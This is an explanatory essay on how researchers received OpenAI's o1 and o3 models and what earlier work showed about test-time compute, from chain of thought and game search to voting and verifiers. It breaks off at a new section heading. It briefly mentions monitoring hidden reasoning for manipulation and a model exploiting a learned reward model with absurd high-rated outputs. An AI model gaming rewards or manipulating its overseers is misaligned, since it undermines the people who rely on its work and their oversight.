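# How researchers received OpenAI's o1 and o3, and what they had expected of test-time compute

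## What o1 and o3 were and what test-time compute means

OpenAI o1 and OpenAI o3 are language models that OpenAI announced in September and December 2024. Both write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to make that reasoning useful. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a finished model uses while it answers a question. Training compute is the computation the developer uses to build the model. For about a decade, most progress in AI had come from larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. With o1, OpenAI showed that using more test-time compute could also make a model more accurate. o3 then scored far above earlier models on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) designed to be hard for AI.

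### How a model generates text, and why written steps help

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, in which the text passes through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic and a single new token comes out at the end. The program appends that token to the text, runs the longer text through the layers to get the next token, and repeats. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the procedure as a recursion. In slightly simpler notation, let T₀ be the question and let F be the function that turns a text into its next token. Then

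Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ · F(Tᵢ₋₁)

where the dot means "followed by". In practice the program often draws the token at random from the likeliest candidates, so one question can get different answers on different runs.

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token it generates. The researcher Lilian Weng, in *Why We Think* (2025), puts it at roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter, or adjustable number inside the network. A model with 100 billion parameters that must answer in one token therefore performs about 200 billion operations, however hard the question. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of working, the total rises to about 200 trillion.

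The order of the computation matters as well as the amount. A model's layers run in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before producing a token. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes that limit, because each new pass can start from results already written down. The journalist Timothy Lee used the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5 as an example in Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*. That exact string probably never appeared in a model's training data, but "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" appeared many times, and a chain of such easy sums leads to the answer, 6.

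A standard transformer that answers at once provably cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network connect. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much intermediate steps help depends on how many are allowed. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, given a small change to the design and some standard conjectures. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve every problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve. These results concern what a transformer could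 compute with the right parameters, and don't guarantee that training will find them.

### From asking for steps to training for them

Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought prompting gets an ordinary model to produce them, without further training, by asking for them or showing worked examples. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a recorded talk of 3 October 2024, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled trying this in 2021 on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He asked how many kilos of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3's direct answer was 46, the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it wrote out 203 kilos for the first lot and 119 for the second, and reached the correct total of 322.

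The method was fragile. Another question was how many of a clarinet, a piano and a dog are musical instruments, and one chain of thought included the statement that a piano is not an instrument. These models also gained little from extra time. Parascandolo said that GPT-2 would get about as far on a problem in months as it did in milliseconds, and that roughly the same was true of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

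Part of the trouble lay in the training text. Models first learn by predicting the next token of existing documents, and people rarely write down the false starts and corrections they make while thinking. Small risks of error also add up over a long chain of reasoning. Lee gives the example of a 50-step problem with a 2% chance of error at each step, where the chance of making no mistakes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A model trained on few examples of people correcting errors has learned little about how to correct its own.

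In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts with good grades more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grade can come from a verifiable reward, which software computes by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning steps. But the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. This is one reason developers begin with imitation.

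A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to produce long, useful chains of thought. In the same talk, Parascandolo's colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that o1's chains were longer and better than those produced by prompting. In these chains, o1 corrected earlier mistakes, changed its approach, and broke hard problems into smaller ones. Users did not have to ask it to work in steps. OpenAI gave few other details of the training, so outsiders had to guess at the rest.

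The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle to compare the output of an ordinary system with that of a reasoning system. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. The ordinary system answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer clue by clue. In its chain of thought, the reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the coffee bean.

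### The announcement of 12 September 2024

OpenAI released two models that day, o1-preview and o1-mini, and published test results for the full o1, which it was still developing. OpenAI (2024) described the series as a new level of capability for complex reasoning and so restarted its numbering at 1. It warned that its existing model, GPT-4o, would remain better for many common uses in the near term. The new models could not browse the web or accept files. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got 30 messages a week with o1-preview and 50 with o1-mini, limits that OpenAI raised within days. The smaller o1-mini cost 80% less than o1-preview. It went through the same reinforcement learning process as o1 but had weaker general knowledge.

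Users could not see the raw chain of thought. ChatGPT showed a summary of it, and programmers who called the models from their own software saw none of it. Willison (2024) read the technical documentation on the day of release and reported in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI billed programmers for these hidden "reasoning tokens" as ordinary output. OpenAI suggested setting aside around 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt. A request could take from a few seconds to several minutes.

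OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a research post that shares its title with the later talk, explains why the company hid the chain of thought. OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring the chain for signs of problems such as manipulation, and believed this would work only if it did not train the chain to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the resulting unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage.

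The headline results came from three tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and rates competitors on an Elo scale, as in chess. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table gives OpenAI's figures, and those for o1-mini come from a separate post (OpenAI, 2024).

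| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | not given | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,650 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11th | 62nd | about 86th | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 77.3% |

The rows for one attempt show pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on the first try. (The related pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds.) The majority vote is a form of sampling and selection, in which the tester draws many answers to one question and selects one, here the most common. The product announcement said that GPT-4o solved 13% of an olympiad qualifying exam and the new reasoning model 83%, and those figures match the majority vote over 64 answers. The gap was still very large on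 a single attempt, at 9% against 74%. The 74% came from a model that the public could not yet use, while o1-preview, which was publicly available, scored 45%.

So OpenAI was using test-time compute to generate both longer chains of thought and more of them. o1 reached 93% on AIME when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a scoring model. Repeated sampling helped much less on GPQA Diamond, where voting among the answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. OpenAI also had experts with doctorates answer the GPQA questions and reported that o1 beat them, but said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect.

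### The two charts and their logarithmic axes

Two plots near the top of OpenAI's research post show o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, one against training compute (the amount of reinforcement learning) and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but they are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

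The philosopher Toby Ord took a close look at both plots in October 2025. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads each axis as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra test-time compute lifts accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra training compute lifts it from about 33% to 66%. A straight line on such a plot has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)

and on Ord's reading b is about 30 percentage points for test-time compute. Suppose one unit of compute buys 20% accuracy. Ten units then buy 50%, and 100 units buy 80%. The first gain of 30 points costs 9 extra units and the second costs 90. This pattern is log-linear scaling: equal gains for equal multiples of compute. It can't continue for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%, and Ord takes the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

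Ord had argued in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), that this result is less impressive than the plot suggests at a glance. The logarithmic axis makes progress look steady even though the compute required rises exponentially. Running an ordinary model repeatedly and keeping the best answer also gives a nearly straight line on this kind of plot over much of its range. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this, but OpenAI's plot was not enough to establish it.

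The training line is about half as steep, so by Ord's estimate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more test-time compute. But a developer pays for training once and for test-time compute on every question. Ord compares the choice to giving employees more years of education or more time for each task. The two also depend on each other, since the training made very long chains of thought worth generating.

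### The two benchmarks and the order of events

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of small grid puzzles that François Chollet, a Google researcher, introduced in 2019. He designed them to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. In one puzzle, reproduced by the puzzle-solving project Geometor, the first input is a seven-by-seven grid, blank except for two L-shaped groups of three coloured cells. Each L is a two-by-two square with one corner missing. In the output, a cell of a new colour fills each missing corner, and nothing else changes. The solver sees a few such pairs, infers the rule and draws the output for a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, an answer counts only if the grid size and the colour of every cell are correct. The organisers test commercial models on a semi-private set of 100 unpublished tasks, which they introduced in mid-2024 (ARC Prize,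 *ARC-AGI-1*).

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of hundreds of original, unpublished math problems whose answers software can check automatically. The problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) in *FrontierMath*.

The main events fell within eleven months:

- **11 June 2024.** Chollet and Mike Knoop launch a $1 million prize for progress on ARC-AGI, on the day of their interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *LLMs won’t lead to AGI* (2024).
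- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini.
- **8 November 2024.** Epoch AI announces FrontierMath.
- **December 2024.** OpenAI releases the full o1 and later in the month announces o3. The version that ARC Prize calls o3-preview scores 75% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87% with more compute.
- **31 January 2025.** OpenAI (2025) releases o3-mini, a small model that it had previewed in December.
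- **April 2025.** OpenAI releases o3 to users. This is a different system from o3-preview, and its reasoning can include web searches and running code.

Someone predicting the effects of test-time compute before these dates could have been right on some of three questions and wrong on others: whether more computation per question would help, how much, and how soon. The GPT-3 potato example was some evidence in 2021 that it would help. But a researcher could have expected longer working to improve arithmetic without expecting training and test-time compute together to raise AIME scores from 9% to 74%. A researcher could also have predicted the direction and size of the gains but been wrong by years about when they would come.

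## What had been shown about test-time compute before o1

People who built game-playing programs had known for years that using more computation to choose a move could greatly improve the choice. Nobody had a general way to do the same with a language model, but between 2021 and August 2024 researchers found several partial solutions and measured how much each one helped.

### Search in games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 30 seconds over a move. It used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. If it had to move instantly, it was noticeably worse than the best humans. Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he joined OpenAI and worked on o1, made this comparison in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's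 o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from shortly after o1's release.

Brown had measured the effect in poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in advance, so programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar situations together and used the solution as a blueprint for the real game. Developers could improve the blueprint by using more, smaller groups, or they could use test-time compute by having the program work out the rest of a hand in finer detail while playing it.

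Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared using a finer blueprint with adding real-time solving. They measured exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than perfect play when it faces the opponent best able to punish it. In a shortened form of hold'em, a coarse blueprint with 200 groups had an exploitability of 685 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and a fine one with 20,000 groups scored 346. Real-time solving cut the coarse blueprint's figure to 113 and the fine one's to 71. The coarse blueprint with real-time solving was therefore about a third as exploitable as the fine one without it.

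Real-time solving also helped when an opponent made a bet of a size missing from the blueprint. The usual remedy was to treat the bet as the nearest size in the blueprint. In one test, that left an exploitability of 1,465, while computing a new response reduced it to 119. But extra computation could also do harm. The simplest solving method, which assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, raised exploitability from 41 to 397 in one experiment.

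Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, which beat four top specialists in January 2017 by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Two years earlier, their group's previous program, Claudico, had lost to four professionals by about 91 thousandths per hand, according to the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). Libratus also had a new algorithm for computing its blueprint, so the improvement wasn't due to real-time solving alone.

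Jones (2021) measured how much test-time compute could be replaced by training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself, and varied how much they searched before moving. Jones was surprised to find that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more test-time compute. If the rate holds over a longer range, 100 times more training replaces about 225 times more search. Jones also found that performance at a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew, so experiments on small boards could forecast the results of experiments on large boards, which need more compute.

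Chess, Go, poker and Hex have exact rules, so a program can simulate what follows from a move and determine who wins. This is not possible for most questions people ask a language model. Even among games, the methods did not transfer well. Brown said that Monte Carlo tree search worked for Go but failed for poker. In Imbue's podcast *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), he called the use of extra test-time compute in language models a big open question, and he expected huge gains for anyone who found a truly general method.

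In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a later podcast, Brown estimated that thinking before acting had helped in his games as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. He also recalled telling Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in late 2021 that superintelligence was far off because language models had no general way of reasoning, and he expected finding one to take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown now says that he was wrong about how long it would take.

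### Prompts, votes and trained checkers

Chain-of-thought prompting was a crude way to give language models time to think. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%, but much smaller models gained little or nothing.

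A prompt of this kind gets the model to write a few steps and then stop. To use more compute, researchers turned to majority voting. Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from about 57% to 74%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, voting raised the score of Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on technical text, from 33.6% to 50.3%. Brown cites the Minerva result in his slides and adds that the gains from voting flatten out before 100 samples.

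Gains from majority voting flatten because extra samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a vote over thousands of attempts will almost certainly produce the wrong answer.

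Doing better than a vote requires a way to recognise the right answer. In OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to do this. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the second scored them and picked the best. This improved accuracy about as much as making the first model 30 times larger would have. With more than about 400 solutions per problem, though, accuracy began to fall, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the second model scored highly.

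That checker was trained on whether final answers were right, so it could reward a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a checker on those. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH, it chose a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a checker trained on final answers and 70% for majority voting. This was real progress, but even with 1,860 complete solutions per problem and a large labelling effort, the checker beat a simple vote by only 8 points.

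### How much training could test-time compute replace?

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI brought together the scattered evidence on five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, and estimated how far training compute and test-time compute could substitute for each other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce either kind of compute by about a factor of 10 if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of 10. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a developer could raise the saving to a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000 by combining techniques.

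Villalobos and Atkinson made an exception for tasks where software can check an answer easily and wrong attempts do no damage. For these tasks, a developer could usefully use a million times more compute at test time and cut training compute by a factor of 1,000. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify. They also predicted that AI companies would sell versions of their models tuned to be cheap, and keep much more capable versions that used more test-time compute in-house or offer them to a few customers.

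The rule of thumb has held up fairly well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* checks it against later models on GPQA Diamond. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to match a larger model that used 111,000. The paper describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, though the token counts give a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

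Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* covers a wider set of improvements made after training, including better prompts and tools such as a web browser. Some gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost of training.

*Large Language Monkeys*, released in July 2024 by Bradley Brown (not Noam Brown) and colleagues, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

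On several tests, pass@k rose by a similar amount each time k went up tenfold. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves one time in 100 has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. One that it solves one time in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance. Benchmarks usually contain problems of widely differing difficulty, so each tenfold increase in attempts makes another batch likely to be solved. Log-linear scaling can therefore appear without any new training or improvement in the model.

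The difficulty was picking out the correct attempts. Unit tests could identify the working bug fixes, but the maths problems had no such test. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Meta's Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer for more than 95% of the maths problems. Majority voting and scoring models, used to choose among the answers, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts and often failed to pick the correct answer.

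In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (August 2024), Snell and colleagues looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They gave a PaLM 2 model problems from MATH and let it either revise its answer repeatedly or search among alternatives using a step-by-step checker. Revision worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed more searching. By matching the method to the difficulty, they did as well as ordinary best-of-many sampling while using about a quarter of the compute. With the same total compute, the model could beat one about 14 times larger on easy and medium problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

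This was the closest published work had come to the idea behind o1. Still, Snell and colleagues had to train their model specifically to make revisions and train a separate checker to guide the search.

### Thousands of programs for each puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied sampling and selection to ARC-AGI-1. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes about six days of work on a method that used over 1,000 times more compute per task than earlier attempts.

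Greenblatt used the example pairs in each ARC-AGI task to test programs written by GPT-4o. He showed the model the examples, asked it to reason about the rule, and had it write a Python program that turned each input into its output. He did this about 5,000 times per task. Any program that failed on the examples was certainly wrong. If few or none passed, he took the 12 programs whose outputs came closest, showed GPT-4o those outputs, and asked for corrections, about 3,000 in all. He then ran the programs that passed on the new grid and submitted the three most common answers.

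Much of the effort went into helping GPT-4o see. It failed completely to read the colours of cells in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, so Greenblatt added text versions that listed the position of every shape and the differences between input and output. His results on 100 public evaluation tasks were:

| Method | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
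| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

Greenblatt fitted a line to the results for the best prompt, without corrections, and found a gain of about 3 percentage points for each doubling of the number of samples. How many samples would the prompt have needed to reach 50% on its own? From 34% that is another 16 points, or 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 doublings, and

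2,048 × 2^5.3 ≈ 80,000 samples

Greenblatt's own estimate was 100,000, which is 5.6 doublings. The two estimates agree if the line rose about 2.85 points per doubling, which rounds to 3.

So the corrections raised the score as much as a very large number of extra samples would have. They solved about 20% of the tasks that were still unsolved. Those tasks made up 63% of the total, which accounts for the 13-point difference between the last two rows. Better prompts also helped. Greenblatt calculated that the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million samples to reach 50%. Sampling alone raised the score slowly, and even with corrections he estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million samples per task. That estimate generously assumed that corrections would keep solving a fifth of the failures.

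The 50% comes from only 100 tasks and has a standard error of 5 points. Those tasks were also public, so GPT-4o's training data might have included them, although Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this explained much of the score. He first presented the result as a record, believing the previous best was 34%. Commenters pointed out that the 34% was for a private set of tasks, and that the same earlier system had scored 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt replied that he would not have claimed a record had he known. ARC Prize later verified that his method scored 43% on the semi-private set, so the 43%, rather than the 50%, is comparable with later scores on that set, including o3's.

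### Patel and Chollet on adaptive compute

While Greenblatt was working on this, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet (*Francois Chollet*, 11 June 2024) and asked him why language models did so badly on ARC-AGI. Patel said that many believers in scaling already agreed with Chollet that models needed some form of adaptive or test-time compute, perhaps through reinforcement learning. But they saw this as a fairly straightforward addition to a large model that already had good representations of the world. Chollet answered that it was not straightforward at all, and that it was the important part.

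Chollet held this view because he distinguished between two things that people call reasoning. The first is recognising a familiar type of problem, recalling the stored method and putting in the new numbers. The second is assembling a new method on the spot from pieces of old ones. Chollet thought that larger models got better at the first and that the usual benchmarks rewarded only the first. He called GSM8K a memorisation benchmark. In his view, the success of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K was no evidence that models could deal with something new.

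Jack Cole had reached about 35% on ARC-AGI-1 with a model of only 240 million parameters. He trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then, for each test puzzle, trained it a little further on that puzzle's own examples. Chollet said that without this last step, the score dropped to 1% or 2%. He took the drop as a sign that ordinary language models were limited by keeping their parameters frozen while they answer.

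Greenblatt drew a different conclusion from his own result. He argued that one must give up at least one of three claims:

- that a score of 50% requires at least a little learning during the task
- that picking the best of some 6,000 programs does not count as learning
- that current language models never learn during a task

Greenblatt concluded that GPT-4o had learned enough from the examples to bring its guesses close to the right rule, since 6,000 random programs would have been useless. He conceded that it learned far less well than a person, because he had needed thousands of guesses.

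Chollet could accept the result without changing his mind. According to replies under Greenblatt's post, he regarded a language model that writes programs, together with software that runs and tests them, as an example of the hybrid approach he favoured. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. A language model can suggest which ones to try, and the software can check them exactly. Greenblatt objected that if merely running Python made a system a hybrid, the claim that AI needed hybrids was not very interesting. One commenter said a language model would refute that claim if it took the puzzle as a prompt and gave back the solution with no program-checker attached.

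Chollet and the believers in scaling disagreed less about the need for test-time compute than they seemed to. They mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to add, much as Brown and Sutskever had in 2021. o1-preview came out three months after the interview, which supports the optimists' view of the timing but does not show that adding test-time compute was easy. Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1 had taken years of research, much of it unsuccessful.

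### One model, one chain, no outside checker

By August 2024, a well-read researcher had good reason to expect that language models would score higher with more test-time compute, especially in mathematics and programming. The researcher could reasonably guess that extra test-time compute would replace about a tenfold increase in training compute, and a much larger increase where software could check the answers. The published papers did not justify inferring that a single model could make good use of a very long chain of thought by itself.

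The methods that kept improving over thousands of samples relied on checks from outside the model, such as unit tests or Greenblatt's example grids. Voting needs no such checks, but its gains soon levelled off. GPT-4o's small gain from voting on AIME is consistent with this, whereas o1 scored far higher with a single answer per problem. Automatic checking may well have been essential to o1's training, but o1 did not need it during the exam.

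The slopes also differ. Greenblatt's 3 points per doubling come to about 10 points for each tenfold increase in samples, a third of what Ord read off OpenAI's AIME chart for o1. The comparison is rough because the tests differ. Nobody before o1 had published a curve like OpenAI's for the length of a model's own reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson had even left chain of thought out of part of their analysis, because people either used it or did not, with no way to vary the amount.

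The o1 team had not foreseen how well it would work either. Hunter Lightman, who co-wrote the step-by-step checker paper, had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths, often with systems built for the purpose. He told Sequoia Capital that he had waited a long time to see a model notice a mistake and go back, and had come to think that a system that only predicts the next token would never do it. Then a new model beat all the special-purpose systems on maths tests, and its chains of thought contained this kind of backtracking. Brown said the team had long discussed how to build in such behaviour, and that it appeared when they simply let the model think for longer, which they had first tried as a baseline.

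Brown thinks this could have happened somewhat earlier, but not with a model as weak as GPT-2, which would have gained almost nothing from thinking longer. He told Latent Space that by October or November 2023 he was convinced OpenAI had conclusive signs of success. Some of his colleagues still doubted that the work mattered much. One left for a rival company before o1's release, believing that OpenAI was overrating the work, and changed their mind only after seeing how their new colleagues reacted to the announcement.

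## What researchers said in the first weeks after o1

Brown told Sequoia Capital that before the release, the o1 team had a big internal debate over whether the maths scores would impress users or whether o1 would disappoint them because it wasn't better at everything. The team wanted people to pay more attention to the chart of accuracy against test-time compute than to o1-preview itself. Brown wasn't sure people would see why the chart mattered, and was surprised that many did. Others thought o1 was just an old prompting trick with a new name.

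In September and October 2024, researchers publicly made four main claims about o1: that it was chain-of-thought prompting built into a product, that it opened a new way to scale, that it was useful but uneven, and that it did not reason at all. Some of these claims are compatible, and several people made more than one.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in a product

On the day of release, Willison suggested thinking of the new models as a "specialized extension" of the "think step by step" prompt, which he traced to a May 2022 paper, but he thought the new training let them handle much more complicated prompts. He disliked the word "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for language models, but he used it anyway.

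Willison also asked on Twitter for prompts that defeated GPT-4o and worked on o1-preview. One of his favourites was "How many words are in your response to this prompt?" After ten seconds, o1-preview answered, "There are seven words in this sentence", which is true. A model that answers immediately has to choose the number before it has finished the sentence, while o1 could draft a sentence first and count its words. But Willison found few examples this good, and expected to keep using GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of his work.

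Other writers thought o1 was a smaller advance. Cybernetic Forests' *A Critique of Pure LLM Reason* says o1's reasoning seems to be as simple as chain-of-thought prompting, with the system supplying the working method that users once had to write into the prompt. The developer Maxim Saplin called o1 an incremental update. In *OpenAI o1 Release is so Reminiscent of Apple Events*, he wrote on 13 September 2024 that OpenAI's charts of o1 beating people in exams gave him déjà vu. OpenAI had published very similar charts for GPT-4 in March 2023.

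People had different reasons for saying that o1 was not fundamentally new. In one forum exchange, a commenter called o1 the first model with strong evidence of reasoning rather than memorising. Another replied that o1-preview was a substantive improvement in chain-of-thought reasoning, but arguably not fundamentally different, because older models could already reason. This commenter argued that GPT-3 had solved simple logic problems it could not have memorised, and that writing out steps would not have helped a model that could only recall answers. The first commenter conceded that o1 was better at generalising by degree, not in kind.

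### A new way to scale

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, wrote one of the most enthusiastic early analyses, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, in Interconnects. He predicted that OpenAI's plots of accuracy against compute would become a landmark in the history of AI. He called o1 a paradigm-shifting model, but also a prototype that was far from a coherent product. He quoted Boris Power, who led applied research at OpenAI, as saying that the release was much more like GPT-3's than ChatGPT's. Power expected o1 to be very valuable for some uses that OpenAI couldn't predict, but he didn't expect everyone to benefit from it without effort.

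In a related Twitter thread, Nvidia researcher Jim Fan argued that large models use many of their parameters to memorise facts, while reasoning may not need so many, according to *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (Ericsson, 2024). Developers could then put less of their compute into the first stage of training and more into answering hard questions. Ericsson saw signs of this shift in OpenAI's usage limits and prices, since o1's output tokens cost about six times as much as GPT-4o's. The smaller o1-mini also fits the argument. Jason Wei, who worked on the models at OpenAI, called it the most surprising research result he had seen in a year and found it hard to believe that a small model could score over 60% on AIME (quoted in Willison, 2024).

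Ericsson thought the training was the real innovation, and used a comparison by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, to explain why. Companies already used a kind of reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which they would prefer, and the chatbot learned to produce answers that this model scored highly. Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo this way. People would say which of two Go positions they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times, and the program would learn to reach positions that a model trained on their choices rated highly. It would soon find absurd positions that happened to get high ratings, and it would never learn directly from winning. Developers therefore can't run this kind of training for long.

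A verifiable reward, such as winning or losing in Go, avoids this problem. Ericsson called o1 the first production-grade model trained with "real RL". On 17 September, five days after the release, he wrote that people who saw o1 as "glorified CoT" (chain of thought) did not understand it, so that view was already common enough for him to argue against.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a prominent critic of claims that language models can plan, also supported the idea that o1 broke with the past. His group had argued for years that language models answer by approximate retrieval, recalling and adapting text like their training data. About a week after the release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) wrote in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1 looked "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models. They put it in a new category, the large reasoning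 model, and described it as an approximate reasoner.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues speculated that o1 was a system like AlphaGo in which the moves were pieces of reasoning. In training, it would learn which pieces tended to lead to right answers. At test time, it would explore several continuations and choose among them. The group kept this guess in a longer paper in October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), and noted that the exact details were still sparse.

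Kambhampati's speculation was consistent with his own paper arguing that language models can't plan, though a forum reader was amused that he had posted the two together. His group had said that retrieval could not produce reliable plans, and it now said that o1 seemed to do something other than retrieval. The group still had serious complaints about o1, which gave no guarantee that a plan was correct and cost them $1,897.55 in less than a week of experiments.

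Lambert also thought that o1 searched while it answered. He guessed that it generated several candidates for each step, rated them, and continued from the best. This would explain the price of $60 per million output tokens, which seemed high for a model he thought was no larger than GPT-4o. Lambert knew that an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but he suspected that this statement left something out. So two of the best-informed accounts of why o1 was new relied partly on guesses about how it worked.

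Some of the excitement rested on very little evidence. The YouTube channel AI Explained tested o1-preview on Simple Bench, the channel's own set of questions. lawwu (2024), in *OpenAI Releases o1-preview*, reported that the model scored about 50%, compared with 27% or less for other models, and that the presenter considered this a new paradigm. The test ran o1-preview at a higher randomness setting than the other models. Thompson (2024), in *Special edition*, raised a running estimate of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 76% to 81% within hours of the release.

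### Useful but uneven

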